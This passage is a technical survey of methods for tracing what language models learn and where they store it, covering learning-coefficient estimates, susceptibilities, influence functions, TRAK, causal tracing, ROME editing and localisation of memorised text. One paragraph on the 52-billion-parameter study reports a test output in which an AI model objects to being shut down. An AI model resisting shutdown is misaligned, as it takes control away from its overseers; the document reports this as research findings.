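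Calculating the volumes directly is impossible for a real network, so the researchers estimated them by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, an algorithm takes noisy gradient steps while a penalty keeps it close to the start. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at the start)

where β controls how strongly the loss limits the sampling. In the simple case of a sum of squares, each effective parameter contributes ½ to the result.

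In a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks, the heads had similar coefficients early in training and then diverged according to what they did. In the second layer, the heads that memorised more common phrases had higher coefficients than induction heads and others with simple rules. Two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient on the full training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. When the researchers switched that head off, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which is consistent with the head having specialised in code.

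Wang and colleagues expect the estimates to rank the heads correctly, but they don't claim that the absolute values are accurate, because nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer. The method also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

Even exact coefficients wouldn't divide a model's complexity among its parts, because the coefficients of the parts, like bits, need not add up to the total. In the toy network, freezing b gives a coefficient of ½ for a, and freezing a gives ½ for b. These add up to 1, but the coefficient of the whole network is ½.

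### From training tokens to attention heads

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a measure that connects individual kinds of data to individual parts of a model. Suppose a developer mixes a small share h of some other data into the training distribution. The *susceptibility* of a head is the rate at which its average excess loss under the Bayesian distribution changes with h, where only that head's weights vary:

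χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here φ is the excess loss, ⟨φ⟩ is its average, and ΔL is the loss on the added data minus the loss on the original data. The second form makes the measure practical because researchers can estimate the covariance by sampling around the existing model, without retraining it on the new mixture.

They can also calculate it for a single token in its context. After they subtract each head's average, a negative value means the token tends to become less likely when changes to the head increase the overall loss, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests the head makes the token less likely. The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each head.

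In a transformer with 3 million parameters, Baker and colleagues used this table to separate induction heads from heads that had memorised phrases. The separation relied on small differences, because a single component explained more than 95% of the variation in each layer. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. It found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as exponents in algebra and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the groups matched features that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a larger Pythia model. Tokens in the same group also had similar susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

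Gordon and colleagues report that a model's susceptibility to a pattern is small at the start of training and grows as the model develops structure that responds to the pattern. Researchers can use this growth to tell when a model learns a pattern. They can't use susceptibility to determine what text a head stores, or how much, because it only measures how the head would respond to slightly more of some data.

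Wang and Murfet tested whether the measure also predicts the effect of changing the data. They used susceptibilities to choose tokens linked to the induction heads, then trained new models in which those tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Induction heads almost never formed when the tokens had zero weight, and they formed sooner and more strongly when the tokens had extra weight.

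A second experiment is more demanding because two different rules fit its training data. Transformers learned to classify sequences of brackets, which they could do by checking either that the brackets were correctly nested or that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should make the nesting rule more complex without affecting the counting rule. After they added these examples to the training data, all 100 new models learned the counting rule. A different set of examples moved models towards the nesting rule, as intended. Wang and Murfet had predicted that this set would raise the counting rule's coefficient, but it lowered the coefficients of both rules, especially the nesting rule's.

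### The gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe's free-energy formula describes how a Bayesian learner's probabilities change with the number of examples, whereas actual training updates one set of weights through a series of gradient steps. Murfet says in the interview that applying the Bayesian account to gradient training isn't rigorously justified, and Wang and Murfet call it "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper by proponents of the theory, acknowledges that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights, but argues that the theory has still been a useful guide in experiments on how networks develop. Wang and Murfet likewise count their retraining results as evidence for the hypothesis. This experimental support is a reasonable defence of the measurements, but it doesn't prove that the formula determines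 when a real model learns something.

Several researchers have tried to connect gradient descent to Bayesian sampling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which gradient descent on small batches samples from a version of the Bayesian distribution. The steps must be small, each batch must be much smaller than the dataset, and the noise in the gradient must change slowly as the weights move. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that late in training, gradient descent samples from such a distribution, adjusted for which regions of weight space it can easily reach.

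*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with added random noise after it reaches zero loss. One of its examples corresponds to the toy network when the correct answer is 0. The loss is then proportional to a²b², so it is zero whenever either weight is zero. If training starts with b = 0 and a ≠ 0, the noise keeps moving b slightly away from zero, and the gradient pushes it back. In an approximate calculation, these small movements also pull a towards zero, and the network gets stuck once both weights are zero. At that point either weight alone can change without raising the loss, so it is the simplest solution in Watanabe's sense.

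For more general losses, Larsson derives a candidate description of how the weights move when the steps are very small. In this description, the weights have the same tendency towards simpler solutions, but he hasn't proved that the training process converges to it. The result also requires noise of equal strength in every direction and a loss that is an analytic function of the weights, which rules out ReLU networks. He holds the dataset fixed and lets the step size shrink, while Watanabe's formula lets the number of examples grow. Larsson leaves open how to connect these two limits.

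## Can an output be traced to training examples, parameters and tokens?

The direct way to measure how much a document contributed to a sentence a model wrote is to retrain the model without the document and see how the sentence's probability changes. Doing this for every document in a corpus of a billion would take a billion training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate that change from the trained model's gradients. Researchers can divide the estimate among the model's layers and the document's tokens.

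### How an influence function works

Take weights θ that minimise J, the average loss on N training examples. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises J + εL(z) instead, and at the new minimum the total gradient is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z) = 0

Raising ε from zero moves the minimum. A small movement dθ changes the first term by H dθ, where H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how the slope for each parameter changes as each parameter moves. The extra weight adds ∇L(z) dε. The two changes must cancel, so

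dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the change in that loss:

d(test loss)/dε = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training gradient, with the minus sign, is the push that the example gives to the weights. The inverse curvature matrix H⁻¹ converts this push into a shift of the loss minimum. The shift is smaller in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the weights that way quickly raises the loss on the other examples. A push along a direction with curvature 100 moves the minimum a hundredth as far as the same push along a direction with curvature 1. The test gradient measures how much the shift matters for the test prediction. A negative result means the training example helps.

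Multiplying the result by 1/N estimates the effect of adding a second copy of an example, and multiplying it by −1/N estimates the effect of removing the example. Suppose a model with one weight learns the average of ten numbers, using half the squared error as its loss. The average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9, so removing it should change the weight by −9/10 = −0.9. The other nine numbers average 4, so the weight actually changes by −1. The estimate is slightly too small because it is a linear approximation around the current minimum.

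This calculation estimates the effect of removing a training example because it accounts for how the other examples' contributions would change. The exact sums over examples in linear models leave out that change.

### Dividing influence among layers and tokens

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries. It may also have no inverse. In the toy network a × b × x, moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the loss, so nothing determines how far a push in that direction would move the weights. Researchers therefore add a small number λ, called damping, to the diagonal of H. They usually also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is calculated as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its weights and has no negative curvature for the usual losses.

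Many researchers make G small enough to handle with an approximation called K-FAC. A layer's gradient is made up of outer products of its inputs and error signals. K-FAC assumes that these inputs and error signals are statistically independent and that the gradients of different layers are uncorrelated. Each layer's curvature can then be approximated from two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the error signals. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the two matrices have 2 × 10⁸ entries in total, instead of 10¹⁶. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects the size of the curvature in each direction.

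Once the layers have separate curvature matrices, the influence is a sum over layers. The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so

influence = −Σ_ℓ Σ_t q_ℓᵀ (G_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ r_ℓ,t

Here q_ℓ is layer ℓ's part of the test gradient, and r_ℓ,t is token t's part of the training gradient in that layer. Each pair of layer and token gets a positive or negative number.

The division between layers assumes that they don't interact. Without this assumption, each layer's share would depend on how we group the multiplication. Suppose a training example directly affects only layer 1, layer 2 adjusts in response, and the test prediction depends only on layer 2. We could attribute the effect to layer 2, whose weights changed the prediction, or to layer 1, which the example directly affected. Using a separate curvature matrix for each layer avoids this ambiguity by setting the whole effect to zero.

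Approximations that treat layers separately can also distort the total influence. In the toy network at a = b = 1, the output's gradient is (1, 1) for the input 1. If this is both the training push and the test gradient, and λ = 0.1, the full matrix gives an influence of 2/2.1, or about 0.95. Treating the two layers separately gives 1/1.1 for each, or about 1.82 in total, because each layer's calculation leaves out the other layer's movement in the same direction.

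But the curvature also protects the shares from the rescaling problem described earlier. If we change the weights to a = 4 and b = 0.25, the network computes the same function, but a simple product of gradients would now give a share of 0.06 to a and 16 to b. If we divide by each layer's curvature, and make the damping proportional to it, both shares stay at 0.91. This works when whole layers are rescaled, but not when individual neurons within them are.

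The token shares need more caution, because a token's share is not the effect of deleting that token. A token's gradient depends on the tokens before it, through the activations, and on those after it, through the error signal. For example, if attention gathers a sentence's content at its final full stop, the full stop may get most of the credit.

### Influence in a model with 52 billion parameters

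Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to apply this method to language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million. They calculated influence only through the MLP blocks, treating attention and embeddings as fixed. In most experiments, they searched at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each, still a small part of the training data.

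No single training sequence explained a typical output. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole output by e, or about 2.7. For eight outputs examined in detail on the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. Influence was still uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output. For six famous passages, the most influential sequences all contained the exact text.

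For larger models, the most influential training texts shared a theme with the output rather than particular words. In one test, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. The most influential sequences for the smallest model only shared words with this reply, such as "continue" and "existing", while the most influential sequence for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks its crew to stay.

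Grosse and colleagues measured how influence was spread over the layers of the largest model by dividing them into nine blocks and averaging the results for 50 outputs, using the top 500 sequences for each. On average, every block had about the same share, but there were clear differences between tasks. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. When they ranked sequences by their influence in the middle layers alone, the top results tended to share an abstract theme with the output, while the top results for the lower or upper layers tended to share its wording.

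The most surprising result was that influence depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various sentences would influence a model asked to supply the name. Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had high influence, even if the wording varied. When the name came first, influence fell sharply, to the same level as when the office wasn't mentioned at all, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. For one set of English sentences and their Mandarin translations, putting the Mandarin first cut the influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation from 0.116 to 0.030. Text with only the Mandarin scored 0.020.

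Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how a transformer divides work between its layers. It processes the words it has already seen from the lower layers upwards, and uses the upper layers to settle the details of the next word. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president" would change how the lower layers read the name, but answering who the first president was requires the upper layers to produce it. This hypothesis about where training data has its effect rests on small changes around the final weights. They acknowledge that a full training run might teach a model to generalise across word orders in ways that influence functions miss.

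### Does the formula predict retraining?

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates matched well for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but poorly for neural networks.

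Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five sources, three of which caused most of it. First, retraining starts from random weights, while the formula describes movement from the current ones. Second, damping holds the weights close to their current values. Third, if training stopped early, running it again also changes the weights in ways unrelated to the missing example. The other two sources, the straight-line approximation and errors in inverting the matrix, were usually at least ten times smaller.

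They conclude that influence functions give an accurate answer to a different question, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function*. In this version, we keep the finished model and look for weights that minimise

average change in outputs + ε × L(z) + (λ/2) × squared distance from the trained weights

With squared error, the first term is half the squared change in each output. For other losses, the Bregman divergence replaces it. The result describes how the trained model would change if it had to fit z slightly better or worse while otherwise behaving as before. It is well defined even if training stopped early or the minimum isn't unique. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the damped formula is the exact influence for this problem, not an approximation to retraining.

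This defends the mathematics well and gives researchers a definite target for checking their approximations. Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against this local response and found that it matched more closely than a simple product of gradients did. But someone who asks what a model would be like if it had never seen a certain book is asking about retraining. Grosse and colleagues did not examine how well the local response captures the training process itself, and they expect it to miss large changes such as the formation of new circuits.

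When training examples are redundant, the effects of removing each one alone can add up to much less than the effect of removing them all. In the earlier example of forty pages with the same telephone number, the forty individual effects are each nearly zero and add up to nearly zero, but removing all forty pages would probably leave the model unable to produce the number. To detect this larger effect, a method has to estimate the effect of the group directly.

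### Retraining, linearising and following the path

Researchers who want to predict retraining have several alternatives. The most direct are *datamodels*, which fit a formula to the results of many training runs. Each run uses a random subset of the data, and a regression predicts the model's output from the list of included examples:

output ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the included examples

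Researchers can test any attribution method with the *linear datamodeling score*. They train new models on random subsets of the training data, add up the method's scores for the examples in each subset, and measure how well the sums correlate with the models' actual outputs. This is more reliable than retraining without one example, whose effect can be smaller than the random variation between runs. But it requires many training runs, which makes it impractical for large models.

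TRAK reduces the computation by treating the network as linear in its weights, as in the lazy regime, and compressing the gradients. *TRAK* (2023) applies the method to image classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and the image-text model CLIP. The method's accuracy depends on how good the linear approximation is, and it is doubtful that the approximation is good for pretraining.

Other methods follow the training path. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) objects that influence functions use only the final weights, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. TracIn instead adds up effects at several points during training. One step of size η on example z lowers the test loss by about η∇L(z) · ∇L(test), and the score is the sum

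Σ_τ η_τ ∇L(z, θ_τ) · ∇L(test, θ_τ)

where θ_τ is the set of weights at step τ. This closely resembles Domingos's exact formula for a complete training record, but it usually covers only a few saved points. It also leaves out how an early example changes every later update. *Unrolled differentiation* includes this by applying the chain rule through the whole training run, at a much higher cost.

Because of randomness between training runs, the same dataset can produce different models, so the effect of an example on "the" trained model may be undefined. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose predicting how the data changes the distribution of outputs across runs. For instance, an example could leave the average output unchanged but make it much more variable. They also derive influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation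 without assuming a convex loss, which gives the classical formula a second justification that is closer to real training.

The Bayesian version samples weights near the trained ones and measures whether the loss on a training example z and the test loss rise and fall together, which avoids inverting the curvature matrix H. If the loss is quadratic, the sampled weights have covariance proportional to H⁻¹, so to first order the covariance of the two losses is proportional to ∇L(test)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), as in the classical formula. Susceptibilities apply the same idea to parts of a network. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), the Bayesian method matches the best classical methods, scales to billions of parameters and is especially efficient for small, targeted queries.

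### Comparisons with known answers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors, uncertain convergence and the definition itself, since changing a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. Model size is no longer the main obstacle. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) credits a method called LoRIF with extending gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters.

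To find out why the methods fail, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could have learned this value only from the documents about that function, so the correct attribution was known. If the model learned a fact from N documents, a method's score was the share of those documents in its top N results.

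TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other six gradient-based methods, including TracIn, never reached 0.35. Irrelevant documents written in the style of the test question reduced TRAK's score to zero. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, did well throughout, partly because the invented names were easy to match.

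Yu and colleagues found two causes. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss also gives a token almost no gradient once the model predicts it confidently. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth the size of the odds-based gradient on the right. The words that state a well-learned fact can therefore receive less credit than incidental words. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a simple product of gradients scored 0.01. Using the odds-based loss raised the score to 0.35, keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 0.30, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

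Finding the right document doesn't prove that removing it would affect the model, so the researchers also ran retraining tests on an older set of facts. They removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found more of the documents the model depended on.

| Method | Score with 1 document per fact | Score with 50 documents per fact | Fall in accuracy, original method | Fall in accuracy, modified method |
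|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of gradients | below 0.35 | below 0.35 | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | about 0.9 | below 0.1 | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 30% | 46% |

The retraining figures are for the largest number of documents removed. The only change to TRAK is the alternative loss, while the other two modified methods also keep only the top ten tokens. Yu and colleagues got these improvements by taking gradients of a loss that the model was not trained on, which departs from the formula derived above. A method may therefore predict the effect of removing documents well for reasons other than the theory.

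Pretraining is harder to test because many texts can support the same ability. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For questions that only the model trained on the full data answered correctly, they checked whether the removed sentences were among the ten most influential.

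On the largest dataset, up to 86% of the best method's ten highest-ranked sentences were relevant for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% were for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the figure was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods tested, and the one without curvature correction was the weakest. These figures come from a favourable test, in which the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. The study also used only one training run for each setting, so some differences could be due to chance.

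Many of the supposed errors may not be errors. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" belongs with "boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the most influential sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two relevant entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the facts covered by the data only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model evidently got many of its correct answers from other text. The researchers didn't remove those other sentences and retrain, so the experiment doesn't show whether they were truly influential.

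Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In the other cases, the attribution method may have failed, or the models may have learned the facts indirectly.

### Influence and storage

*Concept Influence* (2026) defines an example's influence as how much a chosen output changes when the example is given more or less weight. This definition doesn't cover what the model has stored or where. A model can store the whole telephone number even though each of the forty pages has almost no influence. The sentence about the boy's knee can also improve a prediction even if no one could recover that sentence from the weights.

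The numbers for layers have the same limitation. Grosse and colleagues say they give insight into where knowledge is stored, but a layer's share measures how much the output would change if the example pushed that layer's weights slightly further. A further push might have no effect on a layer that already stores the fact well, or it might easily change the answer through a layer that doesn't currently store it. The concentration of quotations in the upper layers is a good reason to look for them there, but to show that they are stored there, researchers would have to alter or disable those weights and check whether the model could still complete the passages.

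## Where do researchers find facts and memorised text in a model?

Researchers look for where a model stores something by switching off neurons, replacing internal signals or changing weights, then checking which outputs change. They have done this for facts, which a model can state in many wordings, and for passages and labels that it has memorised exactly. These interventions can reliably make a model lose a fact or a passage, but the results conflict on which layers held it.

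### MLP blocks as key-value memories

An MLP block multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compare this to looking something up. If kᵢ is the list of hidden neuron i's incoming weights and vᵢ the list of its outgoing weights, the block's output (without bias terms) is

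ReLU(x·k₁)v₁ + ReLU(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Each key kᵢ measures how well the input matches a pattern, and the neuron adds its value vᵢ to the output in proportion to the match. Without the ReLU, the layer would be the associative memory described earlier, a sum of outer products.

Every such MLP block has this form, but the keys need not match anything meaningful. To check whether they do, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer transformer with 65,536 of these neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 neurons at random, collected the 25 sentence openings from the training data that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns were mostly about wording in the lower layers, such as text that ends in "substitutes", and mostly about meaning from layer 10 upwards, such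 as text about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into scores for the next token, then checked whether the top-scoring token matched the one that followed the neuron's best-matching text. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and they matched for at most about 3.5% of neurons in the upper ones. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most neurons fail this strict test of the idea that they store a pattern and the word that follows it.

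Each block also combines the outputs of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each block, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. So although the key-value formula describes the calculation exactly, a neuron is usually not a record of one fact.

Some researchers have nevertheless looked for neurons tied to particular facts. Dai and colleagues (2022) turned the activations of such "knowledge neurons" up or down, which strengthened or suppressed the model's expression of the fact, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single "entity cells" in the early layers of Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the search found the same cell for an acronym and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts.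 In Qwen3-8B, it found a stable candidate for each of 200 entities, but the evidence that these cells affected the model's answers was weaker. A cell that reliably recognises Paris may not store the fact that Paris is in France, but only help later layers look it up.

### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

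1. Run the model normally and save its internal states, one for each token in each layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one internal state with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Measure how far the probability recovers:

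recovery = (p restored − p noisy) / (p normal − p noisy)

For example, if restoring one state raised the probability to 0.4, the recovery would be 0.399/0.922, or about 0.43. Researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which makes the location less precise.

Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of how much each state matters. Meng and colleagues found that the most important states came from MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They concluded that these blocks retrieve facts about the subject while the model processes that name.

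They tested this by changing weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP block as an associative memory. Let k be the vector that enters this matrix when the model reads the subject, and v* an output that would make the model give a new answer. ROME adds a single outer product:

new W = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ, with u·k = 1

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, as intended. For another subject with key k′, the output changes in proportion to u·k′. ROME therefore uses statistics from a large collection of text to choose a u that has a small dot product with other keys.

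The edits carried over to other wordings of the same fact and mostly didn't affect other subjects. When Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit layer 6 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, the new answer's probability rose by an average of 99% of the largest possible increase. This shows that a middle-layer MLP block can hold a fact, but not that training had stored the original fact there.

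### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

Hase and colleagues found that, across 652 facts GPT-J knew, tracing results barely predicted how well an edit would work, even though editing should work best at the layer that stores the fact. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where developers of these editing methods usually intervene, but edits in those layers still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between recovery in tracing and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

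ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, although there was plenty left to explain. It helped most in an artificial task that closely resembled tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject.

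The result also held for another model, another dataset and another localisation method. However, all the facts were simple relations in short English prompts, and the largest model was GPT-J. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites the finding as a reason to test edits layer by layer in Mamba, a different type of language model, instead of relying on tracing to choose the layer.

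Hase and colleagues suggest that a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override the information from the others. They acknowledge that this is puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer. They also defend tracing as a way to study the model's internal signals. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits at that token.

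### Signals, edits and storage

The toy network a × b × x shows why these methods can disagree. Suppose a developer fixes a at 1 and trains only b, which rises from 0 to 1 as the network learns to output 1 for the input 1. Everything the network learned is in b. Setting the input to 0 makes the output fall to 0, and restoring the hidden value a × x to 1 brings the output back completely. Tracing therefore highlights the signal from a, although a was never trained. Editing also fails to single out b, because doubling either weight makes the network output 2.

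Tracing therefore shows where information passes through the model, and editing shows where a change succeeds. Neither method identifies which weights store what the model learned in training. A more direct test is to replace some of the trained weights with weights from another point in training and check what the model can still recall.

### Wrong labels in image classifiers

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues used this kind of test on image classifiers. They gave a random wrong label to 10% of the training images in standard datasets, then trained two convolutional networks and a small vision transformer on these datasets. The networks had to memorise these labels because no general pattern predicts them. Researchers commonly believed that such memorisation happens in the last few layers.

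Maini and colleagues first replaced the weights of one layer at a time with that layer's weights from earlier in training. Until the 30th pass through the data, the networks gave the assigned label for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Rewinding the last layers to before that point had little effect, which suggests that those layers did not store the labels. The layers that mattered varied between networks, and they also mattered for correctly labelled images.

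They then reset one layer of a nine-layer network to its random starting weights and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, though the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce the labels. When the network no longer gives the wrong labels, the result is harder to interpret, because retraining may have found a different solution. On handwritten digits, retraining one layer at first restored more than 70% of the wrong labels, but the share had fallen below 10% by the end.

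The researchers also looked for individual neurons, counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. They switched off the most important neurons one by one until the prediction for a chosen image changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Both sets of neurons were scattered over several layers. Switching off the neurons for a mislabelled image did less harm to the network's other predictions.

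In a further experiment, the researchers influenced where memorisation happened by keeping some neurons active throughout training and activating others only for particular images. Removing the image-specific neurons reduced the network's accuracy at reproducing the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network now got wrong were unusual or ambiguous, or in fact had an incorrect label in the original dataset.

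### Passages that language models recite

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model. They found 442 training passages for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. The gradients for these passages were spread over many layers, but in the lower layers they were larger than the gradients for other passages.

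The researchers then trained the model to forget a passage while penalising any change in how it continued other text. Changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed memorised passages more effectively than changing all the weights, and affected other continuations less. Changing a random 0.1% did not work. Even the best method somewhat affected other text, and teaching the model an alternative wording was harder than making it forget the original.

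One attention head in a low layer attended mainly to rare or distinctive words, such as "Washington" and "email". In one passage, replacing "email" with a random token shortened the model's exact continuation by 45 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the part the model had to complete. Rare words help identify a passage, so this head may supply the key for looking up text stored elsewhere in the model.

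Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, extended this work to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method also fixes a problem with the earlier formula for a complete training record, which leaves a remainder when training takes steps of finite size. They average the gradient of a passage's loss along the straight line between the old and new weights. The change in that loss is then exactly

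−(average gradient) · (amount subtracted from the weights), with the sign reversed if the second factor is written as the change in the weights

Under Adam, the change in the weights is a sum of one term for each training example in the batch, one for momentum (the effect of earlier gradients) and one for weight decay. The change in loss can therefore be split into the same terms, and also by layer. For Pythia, the researchers had to approximate this split by simulating single updates at saved checkpoints, leaving out momentum and estimating Adam's scaling factors.

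When a model trained on a memorised passage, the update was aligned with that passage's own gradient mainly in the lower layers and the MLP blocks. For passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, updates from other text pushed in the opposite direction, especially in the lowest layers. This may explain why memorising those passages took so many appearances. Updates from other text pushed back little against passages that the models had memorised from five or fewer appearances.

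Eichin and colleagues then zeroed the weights that had contributed most to learning the passages. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing at most 0.002% of the weights stopped it from reciting any of the sampled passages and changed its loss on other text by less than 0.1. They had to leave out the embedding table, which training had changed more than any other part, because zeroing weights there damaged ordinary predictions as much as recitation. Most of the weights they zeroed were in attention blocks, even though the updates had been best aligned in the MLP blocks.

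In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head stopped recitation. If one head affects all the sampled passages, it is more likely a shared step in retrieving them than the place where each is stored. Eichin and colleagues also describe it as a shared mechanism.

Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If an edit leaves a model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, its chance of reciting 50 tokens without a mistake is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A small loss of information about each token can therefore cause a large fall in exact recitation.

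### Memorisation in flat directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorisation in directions in weight space instead of in layers or neurons. Earlier research had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, so small changes to the weights quickly spoil the prediction. But different memorised examples are sensitive to changes in different directions. A direction with curvature 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.01, while a direction with curvature 1 for every example has an average of 1. Averaged over the data, the loss should therefore curve less along directions used for memorised examples than along those used for general abilities.

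They used K-FAC, the approximation described for influence functions, to split each MLP matrix into components and estimate the average curvature of each. They then kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and removed the rest. In the open language model OLMo-2 7B, they edited upper layers 23 to 25. For comparison, they also tried BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples of memorised text which weights to switch off, and a simpler edit that removes the parts of each matrix with the smallest singular values.

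| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
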